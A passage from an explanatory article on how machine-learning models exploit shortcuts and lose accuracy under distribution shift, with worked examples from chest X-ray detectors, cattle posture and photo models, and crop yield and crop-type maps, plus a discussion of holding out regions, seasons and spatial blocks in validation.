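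A model can get a high AUC on the pooled test set just by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in that set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It will rank a random pneumonia case above a random other case with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In about a quarter of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, and each tie counts as half. This brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they tried it.

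Within one hospital, the first factor is the same for every patient, so it does not affect their ranking. At a third hospital, the network has no correct value for this factor and may apply Mount Sinai's rate to any image that looks like Mount Sinai's.

The pneumonia rates differed partly for medical reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. But the software that labelled the images from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The shortcut would work equally well if labelling caused the whole difference.

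Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified hospitals, not for the pneumonia detectors. They divided each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most strongly, and on some images the network had detected the metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, since it could do so from most of the other regions.

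These maps show that the hospital's identity was available to the pneumonia detectors, but not that they used it. Evidence that they did comes from an experiment with five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
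|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The detectors scored better on the pooled patients when the hospital was a stronger predictor of disease, so they clearly used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that this made them worse in Indiana. All four detectors trained on lopsided disease rates scored below the balanced one there, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals overlap. The detector trained on the full pooled data had the highest Indiana score, although the disease rates in its training data were also very lopsided. It also had more training images. An auditor can be confident that the 0.931 score was inflated, but not that the shortcut made performance much worse at other hospitals.

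Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. A network could distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error on 6,254 images, and pneumonia rates also differed between the two, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

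### COVID-19 detectors and edited X-rays

COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case of this problem. Many developers in 2020 used data sets in which all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others from another, so the disease rates at the two sources were 100% and 0%. A network that recognises the source can score perfectly on such data without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors from data of this kind and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint of a study published in 2021.

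Their Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with the NIH images. Dataset II, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, combined COVID-19 images with older, COVID-free images from the same region of Spain. Detectors trained on Dataset I scored an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Detectors trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 on held-out images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detectors lost about half of their advantage over guessing when moved from Dataset I to Dataset II, and 60% when moved the other way.

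DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks showed just as large a drop. Concept shift was also possible, because images in publications probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than images of patients who merely tested positive. But the drop persisted when the team counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

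To find the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps (attribution maps of images) with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares an image with many real images instead of one blank picture. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. These features were possible shortcuts, but a map might highlight a white letter on a black background simply because it is conspicuous, as happened with the watermark on the cat and dog pictures.

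They then trained a CycleGAN, in which one network converts COVID-negative images into convincing COVID-positive ones and another does the reverse. Two further networks learned to tell converted images from real ones, and a penalty for failing to recover the original image discouraged unnecessary changes. The converters made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Since the converters learned from the images and not from the detectors, their changes show how the two sources differ. The detectors reliably assigned converted images to the new class, so the changes included enough of the features the detectors relied on to reverse their classifications. But the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so this test cannot show which of them mattered.

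In one manual edit, the researchers swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and changed nothing else. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by as much, and only four raised the negative image's by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57, more than nearly all random patches did.

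The markers pushed the two predictions in opposite directions, which their conspicuousness alone would not explain. The edits therefore showed that marker style and shoulder position affected the output on those images, but not how much of the AUC depended on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the detectors' performance, but they base this mainly on the drop in performance at outside hospitals and on their evidence that some shortcuts still work there.

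For example, they found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If COVID-19 is associated with the same sex or beam direction at both hospitals, a detector that relies on these will pass a test at the new hospital. It will keep working at least until hospitals change how they take X-rays, but it may be useless to a doctor. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. This network could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

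DeGrave said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* that doctors had probably not used the detectors, largely because they diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. A developer can also look for some shortcuts before training a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate a data set's positive images from its negative ones, its cue is a shortcut in that data set. The method found that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early data set from computer scientists, but that neither was in three data sets curated by medical professionals.

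### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

Outside tests now cover more hospitals and more kinds of network, and their results vary widely. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven image networks on each of four public data sets and tested them on all four. They used only images with the same beam direction to remove that source of shift. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the seven networks, averaged over five diseases and "no finding".

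| Trained on | Stanford | Boston | NIH | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| Boston | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| NIH | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| Spain | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Many of the outside scores are close to guessing, but some networks did not score lower at other hospitals. ResNet101, trained at Stanford, scored 0.816 there and 0.880 in Spain. ResNet50, a shallower network of the same design, fell from 0.828 at Stanford to 0.590 in Spain. Rafferty and Rajan used only one random seed, so some of these differences may come from random variation in training. A network they trained to identify an image's source was almost always right, so the images still contain the information that Zech and colleagues worried a detector could use.

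Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found much smaller losses. On the NIH images, they trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On eight findings at Stanford, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for DenseNet and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer. On ten findings at two hospitals in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for DenseNet and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the transformer. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on each label in Hanoi, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

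When networks trained on NIH images were tested on Stanford images, one study found a loss of about 0.04 and the other found that the networks were barely better than guessing. Labels are unlikely to explain all of this difference. Rafferty and Rajan tested against labels extracted by software, but networks trained at Stanford could predict those labels fairly well. The studies also used different findings, image preparation and training methods, and neither shows which of these mattered. It is too early to say that the loss has shrunk since 2018. Both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks had been pretrained on everyday photographs, so their results do not show whether large models pretrained on chest X-rays lose less.

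Some of the loss may come from differences between patients rather than from shortcuts. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes written before each X-ray to estimate how likely the patient was to have a given finding. Models tended to have a lower AUC among patients with a higher estimated likelihood. A model that had learned no shortcut could therefore still have a lower AUC at a hospital with more such patients.

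A good AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Chapagai and colleagues kept the thresholds they had tuned at NIH, as a hospital might if it installed the model unchanged. At Stanford, DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%. It still usually ranked patients with the condition above those without it, with an AUC of 0.83. A sample of labelled local X-rays would have revealed the problem and let the hospital set a new threshold.

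The same study tested whether saliency maps can warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. For each finding that a network flagged, the researchers divided the share of the map's importance that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A ratio of 1 means the map does not favour the chest. At all three sites, DenseNet's median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags fell below 1. These maps look much more reassuring than the COVID-19 detectors' maps, but they do not rule out a site shortcut, because the chest region may also show which hospital took the image.

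The maps also did not identify errors at NIH. A correct DenseNet flag had a map more concentrated on the chest than a wrong one 48% of the time, about what chance would give. Confidence, measured as the prediction's distance from its threshold, ranked the correct flag higher 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for the maps and 69% for confidence. An error detector fitted at NIH using both measures learned to treat concentration on the chest as a slight sign of error. In Hanoi it was a sign of a correct flag, so adding the maps made the detector worse there. Keeping only the half of DenseNet's flags with the highest confidence reduced the share of false flags in Hanoi from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50%.

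## A cattle posture model carried from one summer to the next

In June 2026, researchers in Potsdam published a study that moved a model between two summers on the same farm, whereas the hospital studies moved models between places. The model classifies whether a cow is standing or lying down. Lying time matters to farmers because lameness and heat both change it. The researchers had correct labels for both summers, computed SHAP values in both, and trained versions of the model with and without each kind of sensor. Their results therefore show how a failing model's attributions behave and whether an auditor could have learned more by removing inputs.

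The herd consists of 180 beef cattle on pasture in Brandenburg. Observers noted the postures of 106 animals on nine days between July and September 2024, and of 43 animals new to the study on three days in August 2025, always before noon. For each minute, the model receives readings from up to three sources: a collar that measures movement at the neck, a rumen bolus (a capsule in the animal's stomach), and a weather station that records conditions on the pasture.

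The model is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. On collar data from 2024, logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network for sequences did about as well. That comparison does not show which model would have transferred best.

The cattle were standing in about 80% of the records, so a model that always answered "standing" would be right 80% of the time. The researchers therefore report macro-F1. For each posture,

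$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP counts the minutes that the model correctly assigned to the posture, FP those it wrongly assigned to it, and FN those it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two postures' scores, and 1 is perfect.

### Four tests

The researchers tested the model in four ways. In the random split, they divided individual minutes between training and testing, so the same cow could appear in both. In the grouped split, they assigned all of an animal's minutes to either training or testing, and repeated this ten times. In the leave-one-animal-out test, they trained on every animal but one, tested on that one, and averaged the scores over animals. In the cross-year test, they trained on 2024 data and tested on the 43 new animals in 2025. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

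| Test | Collar | Collar and weather | Collar and bolus | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Grouped split | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Leave one animal out | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Cross-year | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A cow that lies down for an hour produces sixty similar records, and a random split puts some in the training data and the rest in the test data. Having the same cows in both sets hardly helped the collar model, which scored 0.88 with shared cows and 0.87 with separate ones. It helped the model with all sensors more (0.99 against 0.94), probably because weather and bolus readings make it easier to match a test minute with neighbouring minutes in the training data.

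*Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* (2025) reviewed 119 studies that classified animal behaviour from accelerometer data. Of these, 94 had not tested their models well enough to reveal overfitting, so readers can't tell whether their models are sound.

The Potsdam researchers describe the loss as a fall of almost half, from 0.94 to 0.49. The 0.94 comes from the grouped split, which pools the minutes of many animals before scoring them, while the cross-year score is an average over animals. The leave-one-animal-out test also averages over animals, so the comparable fall is from 0.89 to 0.49. Even within 2024, that test showed that the model's performance varied widely between animals. The average F1 for lying was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across animals, and for some animals the model did little better than chance.

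None of the four tests held out a day in 2024. When the researchers left out one cow, the model still trained on other cows observed on the same mornings. Cattle in a herd tend to lie down at similar times, so the model could use a particular combination of temperature and humidity to predict what most of the herd was doing. Leaving out each of the nine days in turn would have removed this advantage. A developer could have run that test in the autumn of 2024, using the records already on file.

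### Bolus activity and the domain classifier

In the model with all sensors, the bolus's measure of activity had the largest SHAP values in 2024. It still had the largest in 2025, when the model's predictions had become poor. An auditor who compared the two rankings without labels for 2025 might have concluded that the model was working as before. As in the irrigation example, the model failed while its attributions stayed the same, at least at the top of the ranking, but this time on a real farm.

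The inputs on the farm had also changed between the two years, so this was not a pure case of concept shift. A domain classifier trained to tell the two years apart reached an AUC of 0.99 with all inputs. A ranking of the inputs can hide such a change because it keeps only the order of their average importance.

Part of the change may come from how the bolus computes activity. DigiMuh's *Column dictionary*, which documents a different cattle database, lists several activity measures from boluses made by smaXtec. The basic one is an accelerometer reading in arbitrary units, while others compare the animal with its herd's average. If the measure is relative to the herd, a cow that moved as much as last summer could get a different reading because the rest of the herd had changed. The Potsdam researchers do not say which measure they used.

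The AUC of 0.99 is less informative than it looks. All the animals on the pasture share the same weather at any given minute, and the data cover only twelve days, so the weather readings almost identify the date. An auditor could find out how much of the 0.99 is due to this by training the same classifier to distinguish some days of 2024 from the others. If it scored 0.99 there too, the auditor could learn little about the change of year from the original figure.

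Using the collar's movement data alone, the classifier told the two years apart with an AUC of 0.69. The researchers describe the years as "clearly separated" in a plot of these data, which seems too strong, because the classifier wrongly orders 31% of random pairs of minutes from different years. Yet the collar model's macro-F1 fell by 0.29 between the years, compared with 0.40 for the model with all sensors. An auditor could not have estimated this large loss from the AUC, which indicated a modest shift in the inputs.

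### Removing a sensor and retesting

The auditor can check whether a highly ranked input makes the predictions more accurate by retraining the model without it and comparing the scores. The next table gives the F1 for lying, the rarer posture, and the balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of standing and lying minutes that the model gets right. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The 2024 figures come from the leave-one-animal-out test.

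| Sensors | Lying F1, 2024 | Lying F1, 2025 | Balanced accuracy, 2024 | Balanced accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Collar and weather | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Collar and bolus | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| All sensors | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

No SHAP ranking could have shown that adding bolus data to the collar data would make the model worse in 2025. The addition reduced the F1 for lying from 0.52 to 0.14 and left the model barely better than one that ignores its inputs.

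Adding weather data to the collar data changed the cross-year macro-F1 by only 0.01, and adding it to the collar and bolus data raised the score from 0.39 to 0.49. These scores do not support the caption of one of the study's figures, which attributes the strongest decline to models with weather inputs.

The Shapley formula can summarise these comparisons if we apply it to the models' scores instead of their predictions. Let v(T) be the macro-F1 of a model trained on the collar plus the sensors in T. With only two sensors to add, the Shapley value is the average of what a sensor adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For the bolus in 2025, this gives

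$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.39-0.54)+(0.49-0.53)\bigr] = -0.095.$$

The bolus went from slightly useful in 2024, when its value was +0.015, to harmful in 2025. Weather was on average equally useful in both years, with a value of +0.045 in each. Calculating these values requires labels for both years.

It is unclear from these results how much of the full model's failure came from its top-ranked input. The researchers computed the SHAP ranking for the model with all sensors, and removing the bolus from that model raises its cross-year macro-F1 only from 0.49 to 0.53. The large fall in the lying score comes from comparing two other models, one with the collar alone and one with collar and bolus. The researchers call the pattern consistent with shortcut learning, but they acknowledge that SHAP values do not establish what caused the loss.

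A more direct test would shuffle the bolus readings among the 2025 minutes without retraining the full model. If the model's score rose, the readings had been making its predictions worse. With labels for both years, one could also compare how often cows were lying down at each level of bolus activity in 2024 and in 2025. A difference between the years would be evidence of concept shift.

The researchers also emphasise that the collar alone did best in 2025, but the gap between 0.54 and 0.49 is small beside a standard deviation of about 0.2 across animals. If we treat the 43 animals as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, as large as the gap itself. (Comparing the two models animal by animal might give a smaller error.) The gap between the collar and the collar with bolus is about three standard errors, so there is much stronger evidence that adding the bolus to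 the collar worsened performance than that extra sensors do so in general.

Dropping the extra sensors would not have solved the problem either. The collar model still fell from 0.83 to 0.54, a drop nearly three-quarters as large as the full model's, so most of the problem must come from something other than the extra sensors.

Still, an auditor could have learned something useful before 2025 by removing sensors from the models. In the leave-one-animal-out test, removing the bolus from the full model reduced macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.86, and removing it from the collar and bolus model did not reduce it at all. The bolus was the input that the full model used most, but it was nearly redundant because the other sensors supplied much of the same information. It seems sensible to leave out an input that strongly affects the predictions but barely affects the score, if nobody can explain why its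 relation to posture should hold next summer. The SHAP ranking helps an auditor choose which input to remove first.

### What else changed between the summers

The cross-year macro-F1 scores may exaggerate the loss, because they don't match the scores for the individual postures. In the other three tests, macro-F1 is the average of the scores for standing and lying, apart from rounding. In 2025 the full model scored 0.86 for standing and 0.41 for lying, which average to 0.64, but its reported macro-F1 is 0.49. The other sensor sets show similar gaps.

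A likely reason is that some animals showed only one posture while the observers were watching. Suppose a cow stood all morning and the model wrongly classified one of her minutes as lying. Her F1 for lying is then 0, and her macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5, even if every other minute is right. If the researchers counted such cows in the average for macro-F1 but left them out of the average for lying, the figures would diverge in this way. If this guess is right, some of the fall reflects how few postures each cow showed in three days. But the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.62 suggests the model did get much worse.

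The researchers report that the two postures were also intrinsically harder to tell apart in the 2025 data, and think that labels for borderline moments, such as a cow starting to lie down, may have contributed. A model trained on cows from 2025 would therefore probably also have scored below 0.89 on other cows from that summer. The drop from 0.89 to 0.49 combines the effect of moving the model to a new summer with the greater difficulty of the new data. To isolate the effect of the move, an auditor should compare the 2024 model with one trained on 2025 cows, using the same 2025 test animals for both.

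Both the year and the animals changed. In 2024, half of the cattle were Aberdeen Angus and a third were crossbred. In 2025, 35 of the 43 were crossbred and only seven were Aberdeen Angus. The study can't separate the effect of a new summer from the effects of new animals or of three particular August mornings. Observing some of the 2024 animals again in 2025 would have helped, because a failure on those animals could not be explained by their being new to the model.

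Posture is hard to classify partly because the standing class includes cows that are feeding, walking or ruminating. In *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System Using Tri-Axial Accelerometers*, a collar model recognised lying well but did worse on standing, possibly because different behaviours produce similar neck movements. Cattle ruminate both standing and lying, for example. The labels came from only three animals, so the result is weak evidence about other herds, but it suggests why developers want a second sensor.

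The Potsdam researchers argue that the problem is general by citing a fall in accuracy from about 94% to 60% between data sets. They attribute these figures to *Development and Analysis of a CNN- and Transfer-Learning-Based Classification Model* (Bloch, Frondelius and colleagues, 2023), a study that classified the feeding behaviour of dairy cows. The result makes it more plausible that accelerometer models transfer badly, but we can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a posture model would lose.

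### Cattle photographs from six years

With only one later summer, nobody can tell whether 2025 was a typical year. In *BoviShift*, Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah (2026) compared more years, using photographs instead of sensors. Their data cover 2,657 cattle that a marketplace in Bangladesh offered for sale between 2021 and 2026, and no animal appears in more than one year. They trained an image network to estimate several traits and tested it in three ways, always on animals it had not been trained on. The first test used animals from the same years as the training data, 2021 to 2024. In the second, the network trained on 2021 to 2023 and was tested on 2025. In the third, it trained on 2021 to 2024 and was tested on 2026.

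| Trait and measure | Unseen animals, same years | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed, macro-F1 | 0.469 | 0.402 | 0.312 |
| Coat colour, macro-F1 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.657 |
| Weight, mean error in kg | 33.8 | 64.4 | 38.9 |
| Weight, error from always guessing the training mean | 53.2 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

An auditor with only the 2025 results would have approved the colour estimates and rejected the weight estimates, which were worse than a constant guess. In 2026 the weight estimates were much better than a constant guess, but the colour estimates were much worse than in 2025. The share of red cattle barely changed between those years (50.9% and 49.2%), so label shift is a poor explanation for the decline in the colour estimates. The cause might be a change in the lighting, the cameras or the way sellers record colour.

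The weight figures also depend heavily on chance in training. The 2025 error is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seed, and one of them had an error of 45.9 kg. The 2026 result comes from a single run with the same seed as that one. With this seed alone, the weight estimates beat a constant guess in both years, and the apparent recovery shrinks from 25.5 kg to 7.0 kg. The Potsdam scores for 2025 could similarly depend on chance, though a different kind of model may vary less between runs.

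As in Potsdam, testing on held-out animals did little to show how the model would perform in a later year. When Shagor and colleagues split the photographs at random, 899 of the 913 test animals also appeared in the training data. Splitting by animal instead raised the average weight error per photograph only from 35.3 to 36.8 kg, and the score for colour improved slightly. They recommend testing on a held-out future year, training several times with different seeds, and scoring each animal instead of each image. They also note that the animals and recording practices in their data changed along with the year. The average recorded height fell by more than four inches between 2021 and 2022, probably because people had started measuring the cattle differently.

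## Crop models tested on countries and harvests they had not seen

The Potsdam researchers had only one later summer to test on, so they could run their cross-year test only once. Crop researchers often have records from several countries or many harvests, so they can hold out each country or harvest in turn. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) did this with maize yields in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania.

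The data consist of 6,404 yields from 2017 to 2022, mostly from surveys and trials on individual farms. For each location, Adjei combined a growing season's satellite images into one image and prepared three alternative sets of inputs. The first contains the brightness in ten colour bands, four indices of greenness and moisture, and three rainfall statistics. The other two are embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces from the combined image. One set comes from Prithvi-EO, an IBM and NASA network trained on satellite images, and the other from ViT-Base, which was trained on everyday photographs. Adjei trained a linear model (ridge regression), a random forest and XGBoost on each set.

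The measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where y is the true yield, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true yield in the test. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting that average, and a negative score is worse. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three models.

| Inputs | Random split | Each country held out |
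|---|---|---|
| Bands, indices and rainfall | 0.19 to 0.29 | −0.09 to −0.07 |
| Prithvi-EO | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
| ViT-Base | 0.17 to 0.22 | −0.04 to −0.04 |

The pretrained satellite features made almost no difference on the random split. They did slightly better on held-out countries, by 0.04, but Adjei does not consider this a meaningful advantage because the standard deviation of a model's scores across the five countries was between 0.32 and 0.70. This test is rather strict, because much of the spread comes from some countries being hard for every model. Comparing two models country by country would remove that part of the spread. Still, five countries are too few to show whether such a small difference is real.

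Adjei's study was also only a partial test of Prithvi-EO. IBM and NASA designed the network for sequences of images and trained it mostly on North America, but Adjei gave it one image per African field and did not train it further.

### What the country averages contribute

The random split, which Adjei calls a within-country test, pools all five countries, whose average yields range from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. We can calculate from the published averages that differences between countries make up about 27% of the total variance. A model that identified the country and predicted its average yield would score about 0.27. The best model scored 0.30 and explained only about 5% of the variation between fields in the same country.

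This resembles the pneumonia detectors, which scored well on pooled patients because they could tell the hospitals apart. Adjei did not test whether the crop models could identify the country, so we don't know if they worked the same way. Either way, they had learned little about why one Kenyan field yields more than another, so there was little they could get wrong in a new country that they weren't already getting wrong, except its average yield.

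When a country is held out, the simplest guess for its fields is the average yield of the other four. Pooled over all five countries, this guess has a typical error (RMSE) of about 1,946 kg, compared with 1,850 to 1,908 kg for the models. The models had therefore learned a little that transferred to new countries. Using each country's average yield from official statistics as the prediction for all its fields would do much better, with a score of 0.27.

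The scores near zero also overstate how well a model would work in a single country, because they measure its errors against the spread of yields across all five countries. When errors were measured against each country's own spread, the average score was between −0.47 and −0.63.

Adjei attributes the failure to label shift, since the hardest countries to predict, Nigeria and Rwanda, have the most unusual yields. But any model that predicts close to the training average, for whatever reason, would do worst in countries with unusual yields. Label shift also requires that fields with the same yield look alike in every country. Adjei's suggestion that the models lack information on soil fertility, farm inputs and crop varieties points to concept shift instead, because two fields can look the same from space when only one has had fertiliser. A developer can correct for label shift using unlabelled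 images, but needs local yields to correct for concept shift.

Moving a model to Nigeria also changes what the outcome means, because Nigeria's yields are official district figures that Adjei placed at the centre of each district. But leaving Nigeria out did not help, as the models using bands, indices and rainfall then scored between −0.28 and −0.14 on the other four countries.

### Crop maps of eight countries

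Models that identify the crop growing in a field have transferred much better. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, assembled about 300,000 labelled points from eight countries, covering maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, sugarcane, cotton and "other". They trained models on points from France or the United States and tested them elsewhere, without training on any local labels.

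Their own network, CropNet, receives ten colour bands at five-day intervals from May to November, shifted by six months in the southern hemisphere. To imitate conditions in other regions, they moved each training season earlier or later by up to 30 days, stretched or compressed it, and varied the brightness. They compared CropNet with several alternatives, including AlphaEarth, a published set of pretrained features that summarises a year at each place in 64 numbers. The table gives the share of points that each classified correctly. The last column, calculated from the sample counts, gives the score for labelling every point "other".

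| Trained on | Tested on | CropNet | AlphaEarth | Always "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Belgium | 98% | 97% | 37% |
| France | Netherlands | 96% | 93% | 38% |
| France | England | 96% | 94% | 36% |
| United States | France | 88% | 62% | 30% |
| France | Northeast China | 83% | 40% | 29% |
| France | United States | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| United States | Queensland | 88% | 46% | 47% |
| United States | Argentina | 75% | 29% | 25% |
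| France | Argentina | 77% | 28% | 34% |

Models transferred well between neighbouring countries in Western Europe, even with AlphaEarth. CropNet also did well in Queensland, although that test was easier because it had only three categories (cotton, sugarcane and other). France has no labelled sugarcane or cotton, so Tong and Wang left these crops out when they applied the French model to the United States, and apparently to Argentina too. The two scores for Argentina are therefore not comparable.

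Tong and Wang conclude that the diversity of the training region limits how well a model transfers. Their main evidence is that artificial variation helped most when they trained on France, which has a narrower range of climates. It raised accuracy from 73% to 80% in the United States and from 71% to 77% in Argentina. When they trained on the United States, it added less than two percentage points in both Queensland and Argentina. This fits their explanation, but the model trained on the United States still got a quarter of the Argentine data points wrong, so a diverse training region is evidently not enough. A more direct test would compare models trained on few and many American states, using the same number of data points.

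The CropNet scores may also be slightly too high because Tong and Wang chose the months and the size of the shifts after comparing results in the test regions. A developer without local labels could not make that comparison.

Models that map crop type probably transfer more easily than models that predict yield, because crop type is largely visible from above, while yield depends partly on things a satellite cannot detect. The studies also cover very different farms. The lowest national maize yield in the crop-map study is 5.1 tonnes per hectare, in Argentina, while Adjei's fields average 2.8. Tong and Wang expect transfer to be harder in sub-Saharan Africa, where yields are lower and farmers often grow several crops together.

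### Holding out regions, seasons and blocks

Adjei's test is an example of leave-one-region-out testing, which works as follows.

1. Set aside every record from one region, including all its years.
2. Use only the other regions to make every choice that depends on data, such as how to scale the inputs, what to fill in for missing readings and which settings to use.
3. Train the model on those regions and score it on the one set aside.
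4. Repeat for each region, and report the scores separately as well as their average.

Leave-one-season-out testing works the same way, with seasons in place of regions. The two tests can give opposite results. When Tong and Wang trained the models on American points from 2023 and tested them on points from 2017 and 2020, AlphaEarth classified 95% to 96% correctly and CropNet 91% to 93%. A developer who ran only this test would have chosen AlphaEarth, although in Queensland it did worse than labelling every point "other" would have.

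The calendar may explain part of that reversal. The AlphaEarth features for Queensland summarise January to December 2023, which cuts across two southern growing seasons. But AlphaEarth also did badly when moved from the United States to France, where the calendar is the same. Rice and sugarcane tend to grow in the same places each year, which may help in the cross-year test because a model can do well by recognising the place. A model meant for a new country next year needs a test that holds out the country and the year together.

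Spatial block testing is for records on a continuous map, which may have no obvious regions to hold out. Nearby points tend to resemble each other, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and their neighbours in the test set.

Suppose that researchers are mapping forest biomass (this example is invented), and the forest consists of patches ten kilometres across. Two plots in the same patch have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 in their biomass, while plots in different patches have none. A model knows nothing about why some forests are denser than others, but it can work out from elevation and rainfall which patch a plot is in. If the training data contain k other plots from that patch, the best linear prediction from their biomass has an expected score of

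$$R^2 = \frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With one neighbour the score is 0.36, with four it is 0.51, and with many it approaches 0.6. In a patch with no training plots, the model can only guess the overall average and scores 0. Under the random split, the map would appear to explain half the variation in biomass, but it would be useless in any unsampled part of the forest. The maize scores follow the same pattern if we treat each country as a patch, with a correlation of about 0.27 between fields in the same country and hundreds of training fields in each.

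To run a block test, the auditor first graphs how similar pairs of records are against the distance between them, to find how far the resemblance extends. The auditor then divides the map into squares wider than that distance and assigns whole squares to training or testing. A test plot at the edge of its square may still have close neighbours in a training square, so the auditor also drops training plots within that distance of a test square. Finally, the auditor trains and scores the model as before, rotating the squares until each has been used for testing.

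Adjei recommends holding out whole countries, or at least spatial blocks, as the default for yield models that people will use in practice. But a block test can be too strict if researchers only want to estimate yields between plots they have already measured. The model will then have nearby plots to learn from, so a random split may be closer to its real task. Test records should be as far from the training records as the places where the model will be used.

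All three tests need outcomes from several places or seasons, unlike a check of whether the new inputs lie outside the range of the training data.

### A soybean model that takes the year as an input

*An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (Mello, Kumar and Nascimento, 2026) presents a model that predicts Brazilian soybean yields from the crop year, a label for one of 17 soil and climate regions, and monthly averages of weather variables from September to February. Because region and year are explicit inputs, an auditor can see from the attributions how much the model depends on them.

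The records cover 20 harvests, from 2001/02 to 2020/21. With each season held out in turn, the preferred network had a typical error in national yield of 149 kg per hectare, or about 5%. The error was 223 kg for a linear model with the same inputs and 285 kg for a forecast that averaged the previous five harvests.

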